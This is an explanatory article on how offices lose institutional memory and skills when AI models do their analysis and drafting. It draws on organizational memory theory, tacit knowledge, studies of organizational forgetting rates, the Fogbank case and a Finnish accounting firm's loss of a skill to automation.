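# How organizations lose institutional memory when AI assistants do their analysis and drafting

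## What an organization's memory is made of

Institutional memory is what an organization knows from its own past. Management scholars usually call it organizational memory. Some of it is in people's heads, and the rest is in routines, working relationships and records. Staff draw on it when they settle a case by looking at earlier ones, or when they know which colleague to ask about an unusual request.

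Many offices now give part of this work to AI models, especially large language models, which can read and compare files and write a report in ordinary prose. Delegation to AI here means having a model do the analysis, drafting or recommendation that a member of staff would otherwise have done. The office's files may be as complete afterwards as before, or more so, but much of what staff used to learn by doing the work was never recorded in them.

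The gap between having information and knowing how to use it is older than AI and easy to overlook. Brekke and Yu (2026), in *Why your company keeps forgetting what it knows*, describe a specialist who takes a year of parental leave. Every document stays in the database, but six months later a colleague rebuilds a planning document from scattered inputs and gets two dependencies wrong, because only the specialist knew which files mattered and in what order. The case is an illustration in an opinion piece, not a documented incident, and Brekke and Yu see AI as the remedy.

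### Where the memory sits

The standard account of organizational memory comes from the management scholars Walsh and Ungson. In *Organizational Memory* (1991), they defined it, roughly, as stored information from an organization's history that people can use in present decisions. They identified five places where this information is stored inside the organization and one outside it. They also addressed the worry that talk of organizational memory treats an organization as if it were a person. By 2010, more than 300 articles had cited their paper (Anderson and Sun, 2010, *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*).

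Take a hypothetical city office that licenses bars and restaurants, where a dozen officers decide several hundred applications a year.

| Storage place | What it holds | In the licensing office |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What people recall of past events | An officer remembers why the office refused a bar on the same corner years ago |
| Culture | Shared ways of seeing and handling problems | Staff take a neighbour's complaint seriously until someone disproves it |
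| Transformations | The procedures and routines that turn inputs into outputs | The path from application form to site visit to decision letter |
| Structures | Roles and the expectations that go with them | Everyone expects the senior officer to query late-night applications |
| Ecology | The physical layout of the workplace | The fire-safety inspector sits next to the licensing desk, so the two talk |
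| External archives | What outsiders keep about the organization's past | Court files on appeals, press reports, retired officers |

This list omits the organization's own files. Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, assumed this was an oversight and also objected that the account cited no empirical studies. The omission is awkward because internal files are the part of the memory that a language model can most easily read. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* includes databases and file cabinets, along with the relationships that employees draw on to get work done and the products that reflect past lessons.

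Other scholars dispute the picture of storage itself. *Organizational Memory Studies*, a review of the field by Foroughi, Coraiola and colleagues, contrasts the "storage bin" view with work that treats remembering as a social process, in which groups reinterpret the past and sometimes fight over it. Half the licensing office may remember the old refusal as a decision about noise, and the other half as a favour to a councillor, while the file will contain one version at most. Both approaches remain in use. The storage view helps to locate knowledge, and the social view helps to explain why two people can draw different lessons from the same file.

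Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months studying organizational memory at a telephone helpline that answered personnel questions at a Silicon Valley company. Agents had to begin their answer within 45 to 60 seconds of the start of a call. In one call, an employee complained that an eye-care provider did not show her as covered. During the opening exchange the agent, whom the study calls Joan, used three software systems, the telephone system and a scrap of paper, on which she carried the caller's social security number to a terminal behind her cubicle. Ackerman and Halverson concluded that she relied on many small memories rather than one large one. She did little processing of the information itself, and her mental work was mostly knowing which memory to consult. A single call is weak evidence about organizations in general, but it shows how a well-documented office can still depend on its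 staff knowing where to look, which its documents do not supply.

### Knowledge that people cannot fully write down

Explicit knowledge is set down in documents, data or rules that others can read and use. Tacit knowledge is the know-how and judgement that people use but have not written down, and often could not fully write down. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, who pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist knows how to keep her balance but may have no idea, or the wrong idea, how she does it.

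In Polanyi's explanation, a skilled person attends to the whole (the ball, the patient, the road) and relies on many particulars without attending to them. If she shifts her attention to the particulars, she performs worse. A batsman who looks at his bat, for example, misses the ball. Intellectual skills work the same way. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside under a teacher's guidance. An experienced licensing officer does something similar when she senses that an application is wrong before finding the faulty page.

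Some of this knowledge is harder to put into words than the rest. In *Skills*, a chapter of their book on how firms change, the economists Nelson and Winter (1982) treat this difficulty, which they call tacitness, as a matter of degree. Algebra is easier to teach in words than carpentry, and carpentry is easier than gymnastics. How much people put into words also depends on their incentive to do so. In emergencies, people on the ground have talked a passenger with no flying skills through a landing by radio.

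The sociologist Harry Collins separated three things that the single word "tacit" had covered. In his reply to reviewers, Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, sets them out as follows:

- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realize what a newcomer needs to hear. People could write it down, a bit at a time.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, as with balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science could in principle spell it out.
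- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to the life of a group. Nobody can foresee a way to make it explicit, although Collins does not rule out that somebody will find one.

Collins's example of the collective kind is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baking, but they can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the people who bake, sell and eat bread. The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to a person who lacks them. Collins first encountered the problem among scientists learning to build a new type of laser. Much of the knowledge they lacked was only relational, but they still had to get it by dealing with people who had it.

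*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence for collective tacit knowledge concerns only interaction between individuals and does not establish knowledge that belongs to a group. The difference probably matters little to an office in practice, because on either view a new officer learns what counts as "too loud for this street" from colleagues and cases, not from the manual.

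Machines can sometimes do things that people know how to do but cannot write down. Nelson and Winter remarked that a complex machine may embody what amounts to tacit knowledge, because it does the job and nobody can explain how. Language models fit that description well, since they learn from examples and pick up patterns that no one ever stated as rules. Whether a model can perform a task is therefore a separate question from whether the staff still know how to do it.

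### Turning tacit knowledge into documents and back

Much of the practical advice on keeping knowledge in a firm goes back to the Japanese management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka. Organizations create knowledge, according to Nonaka (1994), in *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation*, through a continuous dialogue between tacit and explicit knowledge. Individuals start it, and widening circles of colleagues test and develop what they have found. Nonaka, Takeuchi and Umemoto (1996), in *A theory of organizational knowledge creation*, name four conversions:

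- Socialization (tacit to tacit): a trainee sits beside an officer at the counter and picks up how to handle applicants.
- Externalization (tacit to explicit): the officer writes a checklist of warning signs.
- Combination (explicit to explicit): someone merges the checklist with the city's policy into a manual.
- Internalization (explicit to tacit): the trainee applies the manual to real cases until she no longer needs to open it.

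The objection is that much tacit knowledge cannot be converted into explicit knowledge. The officer's checklist, for example, captures something of value but not her sense of when to ignore it. Polanyi's account supports this objection. Analysis can identify some elements of a skill, which helps in training, but the learner must still discover how to combine them. To the extent that teaching depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort, the teacher has not told the pupil what to do. Collins's collective tacit knowledge is even harder to convert. A later defence of the theory, *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, names the two premises on which it rests, that tacit and explicit knowledge lie along a continuum and that conversion explains how they interact. The objection applies mainly to the second premise.

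Delegating work to AI affects the four conversions unequally. Combination is work on texts, which language models do quickly and well, but people internalize knowledge only through practice.

### Knowing whom to ask and what to do next

Part of an organization's memory is transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what, which lets members rely on each other's expertise. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea in the 1980s, at first for couples. Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe a transactive memory system as a shared division of cognitive labour. Wegner used an analogy with computer networks to explain that, for such a system to work, a group has to learn who knows what, pass new information to the right member, and plan how to find information through the person who has it.

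Suppose a licensing office receives an application for a bar on a moored boat. No officer knows the rules for boats, but two of them remember that a colleague, Amina, once spent a month arguing with the harbour authority, so they ask her. Her experience isn't on the organization chart. They know about it because they worked alongside her, or because they once asked her something and got a good answer. If they ask a model instead, they may get a correct answer sooner, but they won't learn anything new about which colleagues know what.

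Routines are the other main store of this kind. Nelson and Winter hold that organizations "remember by doing", meaning that they store their operational knowledge mainly through regular activity. They accept that firms also keep formal records, but even where a firm could in principle write everything down, it is often cheaper to maintain the knowledge by using it.

Messages prompt an organization's members to do their parts of the work. When an application form arrives at the licensing office, the clerk who opens it knows to log it, check the fee, and pass it to the officer for that district. The file then prompts the officer to act, and the work continues from person to person in the same way. Each person has to know how to do their task and when to do it. They also have to understand the office's dialect, in which "promptly" or "the usual conditions" has a local meaning that a newcomer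 could not guess. One member's knowledge is useful only because the others have matching knowledge, just as a hand signal for "down a little more" is useless without a crane operator who can read it.

Memory held in routines has two weaknesses. Organizations lose skills that their current routines do not use, and researchers have since measured how fast unpractised know-how fades. Routines also preserve conclusions without the reasons for them. Levitt and March (1988) point out in *Organizational Learning* that routines pass on the lessons of the past, but not the history itself, to people who did not live through it. The licensing office may still require a second site visit for every rooftop bar long after the last person who knew why has retired. A model can apply that rule correctly, but somebody has to know what the rule was for to judge whether it still makes sense.

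### One decision in five steps

The owner of a bar on a street with flats above the shops asks to stay open until two in the morning. The office's work on the request consists of gathering facts, analyzing them, drafting, deciding and recording. The account below describes what staff would be expected to learn along the way, based on the theories above.

To gather the facts, an officer reads the form, pulls the earlier files on the address, rings the police and perhaps walks past at closing time. In doing so, she also learns that the complaints log misses half of what happens on that street and that a certain sergeant remembers the rest. A model with access to the office's systems can now search the files, summarize past complaints, list what the applicant left out and write to the other departments. Nobody then speaks to the sergeant. Levitt and March warned in 1988 that automated retrieval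 would lose the "casual validity checking" of older methods and so make learning harder for the organization. Their warning was about the rigid expert systems of the time, and they argued for it without measuring the effect. Today's models search far more flexibly, but the officer's call to the police is still lost.

Analysis means comparing the facts with the city's policy and with similar cases. To explain why one bar was allowed to open until two o'clock and its neighbour only until midnight, the officer has to reconstruct the reasons for both decisions. After a few hundred applications, she has something like the diagnostic eye that Polanyi described. A model can compare the request with every case on file in minutes, which no officer could do, and recommend an outcome. The officer who reads the recommendation learns its conclusion and perhaps some of the reasoning.

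When a junior officer drafts the report, gaps in the argument tend to show up on the page, and a senior colleague then marks up the draft. Nelson and Winter observe that people teach a skill largely through supervised practice, and that most of what the instructor says is criticism of what the learner has just done. The marked-up draft provides that criticism and also teaches the office's dialect. A model can write a clean draft in the house style at once. The senior officer still corrects it, but no junior officer receives the corrections. The team may also understand too little of its own report to defend it, a gap called cognitive debt.

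The head of the office decides how much noise residents of a lively street should put up with. This is a judgement of tolerance, much like the baker's, and she learns to make it by seeing whether her decisions lead to an appeal, a summer of complaints, or nothing. A model can recommend a decision and give reasons, and the office could let it settle straightforward renewals on its own. But if the head approves forty sound recommendations in a row, she gets practice in approving recommendations and little in making the judgement herself.

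Delegation looks most likely to add to institutional memory at the recording step. Levitt and March note that a good deal of experience goes unrecorded because recording it costs too much. A model cuts that cost. It can turn a meeting transcript into a file note, index it and link it to earlier cases, and it will do so consistently throughout the week. But the officer loses a little practice in choosing which reasons to record. And the note can contain only reasons that someone typed or said where the model could capture them, so it may omit a corridor conversation that settled the matter.

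Knowing the sergeant's name is relational knowledge, which the office could record in a file if someone asked for it. The ability to spot a bad application and a shared sense of what the people on a street will tolerate are harder to record. Theory suggests that people acquire these only by taking part, but it cannot show how much they need to do, or whether reading and correcting a model's work would be enough. It is therefore unclear which kinds of knowledge depend on people doing the analysis and drafting themselves.

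## How fast organizations forget what they no longer practise

Economists were measuring how organizations lose know-how long before language models existed. They began with factories, where the effect of experience shows up in the hours of labour per unit, which managers already record. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled, a relationship that became known as the learning curve. The original curve gives every past unit the same weight, so an aircraft finished twenty years ago counts as much as one finished last month. Later researchers asked whether experience wears off when people stop using it.

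### The retention formula

Their usual model treats know-how as a stock that grows with practice and shrinks without it:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the organization's know-how in a given period, such as a month, and q(t) is the new practice its people get in that period, which researchers usually measure by output. The retention rate, λ (lambda), is the share of know-how that survives from one period to the next without new practice. If λ is 1, nothing fades and K is the organization's total output to date, as in Wright's curve. If λ is 0.95 a month, 5% of the know-how fades every month.

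When practice stays constant, K settles at the level where the monthly loss, (1−λ)K, equals the monthly gain, q. That level is q/(1−λ).

Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers calculate it from a firm's production record using different values of λ, then choose the value that best predicts labour or cost per unit. If something other than forgetting pushed costs up while production was slow, and the researchers have no data on it, the method will count the increase as forgetting.

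### Ships, pizzas and aircraft

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, a 1990 paper by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, gave an influential early estimate of how fast organizations forget. It used records from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. The yards built to a common design, so their productivity was fairly easy to compare. The best-fitting retention rate was about 75% a month, so a yard that stopped building ships would have about 3% of its know-how left after a year.

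Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, applied the same approach to a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by ten franchisees of one brand. The cost of each pizza fell as a store gained experience, but they estimated that a store kept only about 83% of this knowledge from one week to the next, and roughly half after a month. That seems too fast for individual cooks to forget, but it is more plausible for a whole store, since staff in such businesses come and go and take what they have learned with them.

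The most detailed data came from Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, obtained the direct labour hours for 238 of them. Annual output varied from 4 aircraft to 42, which makes it easier to tell learning from forgetting. Over the first 112 aircraft, hours per aircraft fell much as the learning curve predicts, to 226,000, about a sixth of the hours the first had taken. They then rose, with a later peak at aircraft number 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

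Benkard tested several other explanations before settling on forgetting. A strike in late 1977 ended more than two years before hours per aircraft peaked. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll, hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. Adding a retention rate to the learning curve accounted for both the fall and the rise in hours. Benkard estimated monthly retention at between 0.952 and 0.960, depending on how he treated different versions of the aircraft. Lockheed might have set its production rate in response to its costs, so he relied on outside influences on demand and costs, such as world income and the price of oil.

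| | Data | Estimated retention rate | Know-how left after a year without practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Wartime production records from US yards | About 0.75 a month | About 3% |
| Pizza stores | Weekly records from 36 stores | About 0.83 a week | Almost none |
| L-1011 airliners | Labour hours for 238 aircraft | 0.952 to 0.960 a month | 55% to 61% |

This can happen even when individual workers have forgotten little. Lockheed's union contract required the company to fill vacancies from within where it could, and let senior workers displace junior ones during layoffs. A single opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. At ambulance companies, researchers could separate individual forgetting from the effects of turnover because they could follow the workforce as well as the firm. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011) attributes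 the companies' forgetting partly to the decay of individual skill and partly to staff turnover, which had twice the effect. If that holds in offices, the main danger from delegating work to AI may come some years after it starts. Experienced staff will keep much of what they know for a while, but their replacements will never have practised the work themselves.

### How much of this was forgetting?

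The estimate for ships has held up worst under re-examination. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records from the US National Archives and found that the yards' investment in equipment considerably affected the estimates of learning. Part of the increase in productivity also came from a decline in the ships' quality. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used archival data to allow for changes in the mix of products, because a yard that switches to a more complicated vessel will need more hours even if it has forgotten nothing. The rates of forgetting he found were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero".

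The aircraft estimate is also in dispute. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski compared the L-1011 with the MD-80, an airliner built by McDonnell Douglas, where Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they found that costs rose slightly after strikes and soon returned to normal. They also built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft, since airlines sometimes demanded that the manufacturer take parts from unfinished planes for repairs. The model matched MD-80 costs closely without including organizational forgetting. For the L-1011, they used a stand-in for missing data on parts shortages, but forgetting again mattered much less.

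The strike evidence is a limited test of what happens when an organization stops doing something, because strikes are short and supervisors and managers kept working on the line, so part of the organization stayed in practice. The evidence on parts shortages casts more doubt on Benkard's figure, because the method counts the effects of unmeasured problems like shortages as forgetting. Kleiner and his colleagues still concluded that forgetting had a role, though a smaller one. The published retention rates are therefore best read as low estimates, and the true rates may be much closer to 1.

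### What delegation would do in the model

Suppose the licensing office analyses ten difficult applications a month, each adding one unit of know-how, and retains 95% of its know-how from one month to the next. Its know-how will level off at 10/(1−0.95), or 200 units.

The office now gives eight of the ten applications to an AI model. Practice falls to 2 units a month, so the new steady level of K is 2/0.05, or 40. In the first month, K drops only from 200 to 192. Each month after that, it falls by 5% of the remaining gap between it and 40.

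The table shows what a case costs when the officers have to do it without the model, compared with what it would have cost before delegation. It assumes Wright's learning curve, on which each doubling of K cuts the cost by 20%.

| Time since delegation | Know-how (K) | Extra cost of unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | None |
| One year | About 126 | About 16% |
| Two years | About 87 | About 31% |
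| Eventually | 40 | About 68% |

The office's accounts would not show this while the AI model is running, because the officers hardly ever do the work unaided. The cost per application may well have fallen. Managers would discover the difference during an outage, or when somebody had to redo a case that the model had handled badly. If the officers went back to analysing all ten applications themselves after two years, K would take two more years to return to about 167, and unaided work would still cost 6% more than it originally did.

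How fast the cost of unaided work rises depends on the retention rate, so the dispute over the old studies matters here. With retention of 0.99 a month, the cost is only about 6% higher after two years of delegation. With the 0.75 that Argote and her colleagues estimated for ships, it has risen by nearly the full 68% by then. As long as retention is below 1, the final increase is the same, because K ends up in proportion to practice, which has fallen by four-fifths. If retention is exactly 1, the officers lose nothing and merely learn more slowly.

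The slope of the learning curve also matters. Benkard found a steeper curve for the L-1011, where doubling the stock of experience cut labour by 35% to 40%. At that slope, the 31% in the example becomes roughly 70%.

Another assumption is that officers learn nothing from the eight applications they delegate, but in practice they would read and correct at least some of the model's work. Lockheed again provides a rough comparison. In 1978 it began building a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Experience with one version counted for only about 70% as much towards the other, and the first aircraft of the new type took about 25% more labour than one of the old type would have. If checking a draft taught an officer 70% as much as writing it, K in the licensing office would settle at 152, and unaided work would take only 9% more labour. But there is no particular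 reason to expect the same percentage for checking drafts as for building aircraft, and whether delegation is worthwhile could depend on this number.

The formula leaves out a good deal else:

- It has a single stock of know-how. An office might keep its skill at routine renewals and lose its feel for the rare application that goes to court.
- It counts all practice equally. Two hard cases a month may teach more than eight easy ones, so an office that chose carefully what to keep could lose much less than the example suggests.
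- It treats the retention rate as fixed. Benkard thought it plausible that a firm could raise its own rate, for instance by avoiding layoffs or arranging to rehire the same workers.
- It ignores records, and it ignores any improvement in tools that makes people more productive whether or not they remember anything.
- It takes the amount of practice as given. More recent economic models let people decide how much to learn once AI advice is available.

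Finally, none of these studies covered people writing reports or weighing recommendations. Benkard noted that the three industries in which researchers had by then documented forgetting were all labour-intensive, with relatively high turnover, and that learning in them took place mainly in individual workers. Case analysis in an office is also labour-intensive and learned mainly by individuals, and turnover is sometimes high. These similarities are a reason to take the model seriously for office work, but a retention rate for that work cannot be inferred from them.

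### Forgetting by accident and on purpose

The formula counts every loss of know-how as a cost, although organizations sometimes need to forget. In a study of international business alliances, Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips developed a typology of forgetting, which they later presented to managers, with Thomas Lawrence, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* (2004). They ask whether the loss is accidental or intentional, and whether the knowledge is new or already established. This gives four types:

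- Memory decay is the accidental loss of established knowledge. The licensing office can no longer work out a late-night noise limit by itself because nobody has done so for three years.
- Failure to capture is the accidental loss of new knowledge. An officer finds a good way to settle a dispute between a bar and its neighbours, tells no one, and moves to another department.
- Unlearning is the deliberate removal of established knowledge. The office drops a habit of refusing any application from a particular street and trains people out of it.
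- Avoiding bad habits means deliberately keeping new knowledge from taking hold, as when a company declines to pick up a partner's sloppy practices.

Delegation can cause both accidental types of forgetting at once, since staff stop practising what they knew and stop learning from new cases. It could also be a way of unlearning, if managers have decided which skills they no longer need, such as searching a paper index. But one decision to delegate may remove useful and useless know-how together, without anyone having decided which to keep.

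Easterby-Smith and Lyles (2011), in *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting*, define forgetting more narrowly, as loss that is not necessarily planned, and call the deliberate kind "unlearning". They argue that even unplanned forgetting can do good, because it loosens the hold of outdated practices and makes room for newcomers' ideas, which a company can stifle by paying too much attention to what its senior people know. Forgetting can also help managers avoid blame. When a planned rotation moves a manager away from a failed project, the errors tend to go "under the carpet" and the organization does not learn from them.

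Easterby-Smith and Lyles also describe how records can survive and still be of little use. The glassmaker Pilkington kept old records in boxes in a storeroom. Each box had a barcode that identified the person who had deposited it, but there was no list of the contents. To find anything, a searcher had to know who was likely to have worked on the subject, and that person might have left the company or died. A language model could make these records much more useful if someone scanned them.

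### Two cases from nuclear weapons

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. When the government decided about a decade later to extend the life of one of these warheads, the W76, it needed more Fogbank. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. These problems delayed the programme by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost.

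*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, the account Los Alamos National Laboratory published the same year, shows that bad filing and retirement were only part of the problem. Engineers rebuilt the process and followed it as closely as they could, but the product had faults. They eventually found that a modern cleaning step was removing an impurity from one of the ingredients. The impurity had been present in the 1980s, and the material needed it. The original workers had made good Fogbank for years without knowing that their success depended partly on the impurity, so even thorough notes and exit interviews would probably have missed it.

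The engineers recovered the process using old records, surviving material and a lot of chemistry. Lost know-how of this kind is expensive but often possible to replace.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in the textbooks. They drew on interviews with American weapons designers and on the history of how the bomb spread. The designers told them that equations and computer programs were not enough. The programs only approximated what happens in an explosion, and designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. They developed that judgement by designing weapons, seeing the test results and working alongside more experienced colleagues.

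MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that later nuclear programmes had to work out again much of what the first had learned, even when they had help. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They concluded that if design stopped altogether and the last designers died without successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been uninvented. A country that wanted them back would be reinventing them more than copying them. Some of this knowledge could fade even without disarmament, for example under a ban on testing.

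Later nuclear programmes were also slow because fissile material was scarce and the factories to produce it took years to build, so it is difficult to say how much of the delay was due to missing tacit knowledge. A country starting again would also know that a nuclear weapon can be built, which the first designers did not, and would have far better computers. The interviews with designers are more directly relevant to delegation to AI, because the designers already had powerful programs that did most of the calculation. They believed that people who had never seen a prediction fail would not know how far to trust the next one. They had an interest in saying that their experience was hard to replace, but the Fogbank engineers ran into a similar problem when nobody was making that argument.

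### Amnesia in government

Information technology in government offices has improved for decades, but the offices' memory does not seem to have improved with it. In *Institutional Amnesia*, Pollitt (2000) called it a paradox of the information age that many public bodies seemed to be losing their memories even though they could store and retrieve more data than ever.

Alastair Stark and Brian Head later interviewed 100 senior policy practitioners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. JEPP Online, the website of the *Journal of European Public Policy*, reports that the interviewees saw amnesia as a serious problem that undermined the performance of public administration. The interviews are evidence of what experienced people think about their own organizations, but they don't measure how much those organizations have forgotten or whether they used to remember more. Older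 officials also tend to believe that their organizations were better run in the past.

Some causes of forgetting can't be fixed with a better archive. In a summary of Stark's research, ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, lists electoral cycles, media pressure and shifting public attention. Some forgetting is also strategic, because after a crisis it can suit people not to remember. *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government*, by Stark, Gajurel and colleagues, defines the problem broadly enough to include these causes: bureaucracies cannot always recall knowledge of the past or use it.

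Broekema's *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (2025) reserves "amnesia" for a structural inability to retain critical knowledge, and borrows two types from medicine. An organization with retrograde amnesia loses lessons it had already learned but can still learn new ones, while one with anterograde amnesia remembers the old lessons but cannot learn new ones. An office that delegates most of its analysis might look more like the second for a while. Its senior staff could describe disputes from ten years ago in detail, but nobody would know much about last year's.

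Storytellers were the modest remedy that came up repeatedly in Stark's interviews. Agencies remembered better when they had people who knew the history of each crisis and inquiry and could explain to colleagues why the agency did things as it did. But *Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, 2024) also asks how much amnesia is enough, since an agency that forgets too much never learns its lessons, while one that remembers too much may refuse to retry an idea because it failed once, under a different minister and in different circumstances.

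## What happened to skills when earlier work was automated

Lockheed's workforce lost know-how when production slowed and people changed jobs. When a company automates a task, output can stay the same or rise even though staff stop practising. Skill erosion is the decline of an ability, or the failure to develop it, because a machine does the task. Researchers have looked for it in control rooms, accounting offices, cockpits and hospitals, mostly with machines much simpler than a language model.

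### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants, where operators monitor an automatic process and take control when something goes wrong. Designers tend to regard operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, including the hardest interventions.

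Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare operators for these interventions. Someone who runs a process by hand every day can bring it smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After years of watching an automatic system, experienced operators may perform like novices. They take over only when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

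Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people find it harder to recall what they rarely use. Like Polanyi, Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching was little use without practice. The first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand, and she worried that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators, without that practice, could not be expected to have. If so, companies first judge an automated system while the people best able to supervise it are still there.

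Monitoring is also difficult. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can watch a display where very little happens for only about half an hour before their attention fails. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can copy down a reading without taking it in. Bainbridge's more serious objection was that a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't follow them in real time, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable, and he may lack the knowledge to do even that.

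She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's experiments and her knowledge of particular plants, including one where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She did not measure how much skill anyone had lost. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review published three decades later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

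### An accounting firm that could no longer do its accounts

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented case from office work, an accounting firm in Finland with nearly 1,000 employees, which it calls AccComp. Part of the firm's business was keeping other companies' accounts, including records of fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and cars.

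A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from that in its tax return. Accountants have to track the difference, because if nobody adjusts for it, it builds up over the years and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

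In 2008 AccComp bought specialized software for this task, a conventional program built around national tax rules. The accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures and produced a report laid out like the tax form. The vendor updated the software whenever the law changed, and by all accounts it worked perfectly.

Seven years later, managers withdrew it because they wanted the whole company on one central accounting system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets and found they no longer knew how to do the job. The one colleague assigned to keep up with the rules was unhappy with the decision and soon left.

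Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences. The old program had always done this automatically, and some of the accountants had not known the step existed. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, adds that the accountants had been able to request features for the new system beforehand but could not say what they needed, partly because they did not know what the old one did. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

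The researchers discovered this by accident while studying how accountants felt about automation. They held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the software vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms. Only four of these people had lost skills themselves, and they described the loss from memory. Nobody had tested their skills before, during or after the seven years. One accountant in the 2018 paper had never done the task without the software, so it had prevented her from developing the skill. The case is good evidence that the firm could not do the work, since clients and the tax agency noticed the errors, but weaker evidence of how each person lost the skill or failed to develop it.

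### From reliance to complacency

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use a feedback loop to explain what happened. The loop starts when an accountant faces a burdensome task, which she can make easier in two ways. She can do it attentively until she becomes good at it, which takes a long time, or she can leave it to the software, which helps at once. The researchers compare relying on the software to drinking coffee when tired. Drinking coffee is fine, but a person who relies on it alone may never deal with the lack of sleep.

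When the software keeps getting things right, reliance leads to complacency, the assumption that all is well without knowing whether it is. The accountants then paid less attention in three areas:

- Awareness of the activity. They stopped following how the program arrived at its figures. Pressing a key would bring up an explanation, but they rarely pressed it.
- Upkeep of competence. One accountant, whom the study calls Amy, recalled tuning out during internal training, because any change in the law would already be in the software.
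- Checking of outputs. They sent reports to the tax agency without examining them. When the agency had questions, a colleague called Mary copied her replies from text that the program supplied.

As workers paid less attention to the task, their skills declined or never developed. Doing it by hand would then have been harder than before, which made the software even more attractive.

The firm as a whole fell into a similar loop. The accountants had more time for other work, so the results looked good and managers saw no reason to insist on training. Only the colleague responsible for the rules had to attend outside courses. The firm encouraged the others to go but never assessed what they knew.

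The program's built-in explanations may have made matters worse. Because the accountants knew they could look up the reasoning if they needed to, they felt comfortable relying on figures they had not checked.

The researchers do not think this decline is inevitable, since a person can rely heavily on a machine and still examine closely what it does. The loop is their interpretation of the interviews. They showed it to other professional accountants, who found it relevant to their work, but nobody has tested it, for example by comparing firms that enforced training with firms that did not.

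### Why nobody noticed, and how the firm relearned the task

For seven years, nothing appeared to be wrong. The program's reports contained fewer errors than the accountants' own had, so the tax agency, which used to contact the firm routinely, rarely had questions. Staff took this to mean that everything was in order. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Athow (2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating impact*) that the system was in a way "too perfect".

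The accountants never had to do the work unaided, so they never saw themselves fail at it. They also could not report the loss of a step that they did not know about. Managers, who were even further from the work, decided to withdraw the program without fully realizing how much of the fixed-asset work it did or how much the staff depended on it.

To relearn the task, the accountants first looked up old client records left in the program, copied its tax form into a spreadsheet and tried to work out how it had calculated its figures. This was enough for the simpler cases. For the rest, they studied the program's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and worked through example cases together. The firm paid the vendor's consultants to sort out the most difficult accounts. It also sent staff on chamber of commerce courses, which were now compulsory, and had them write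 their own manuals.

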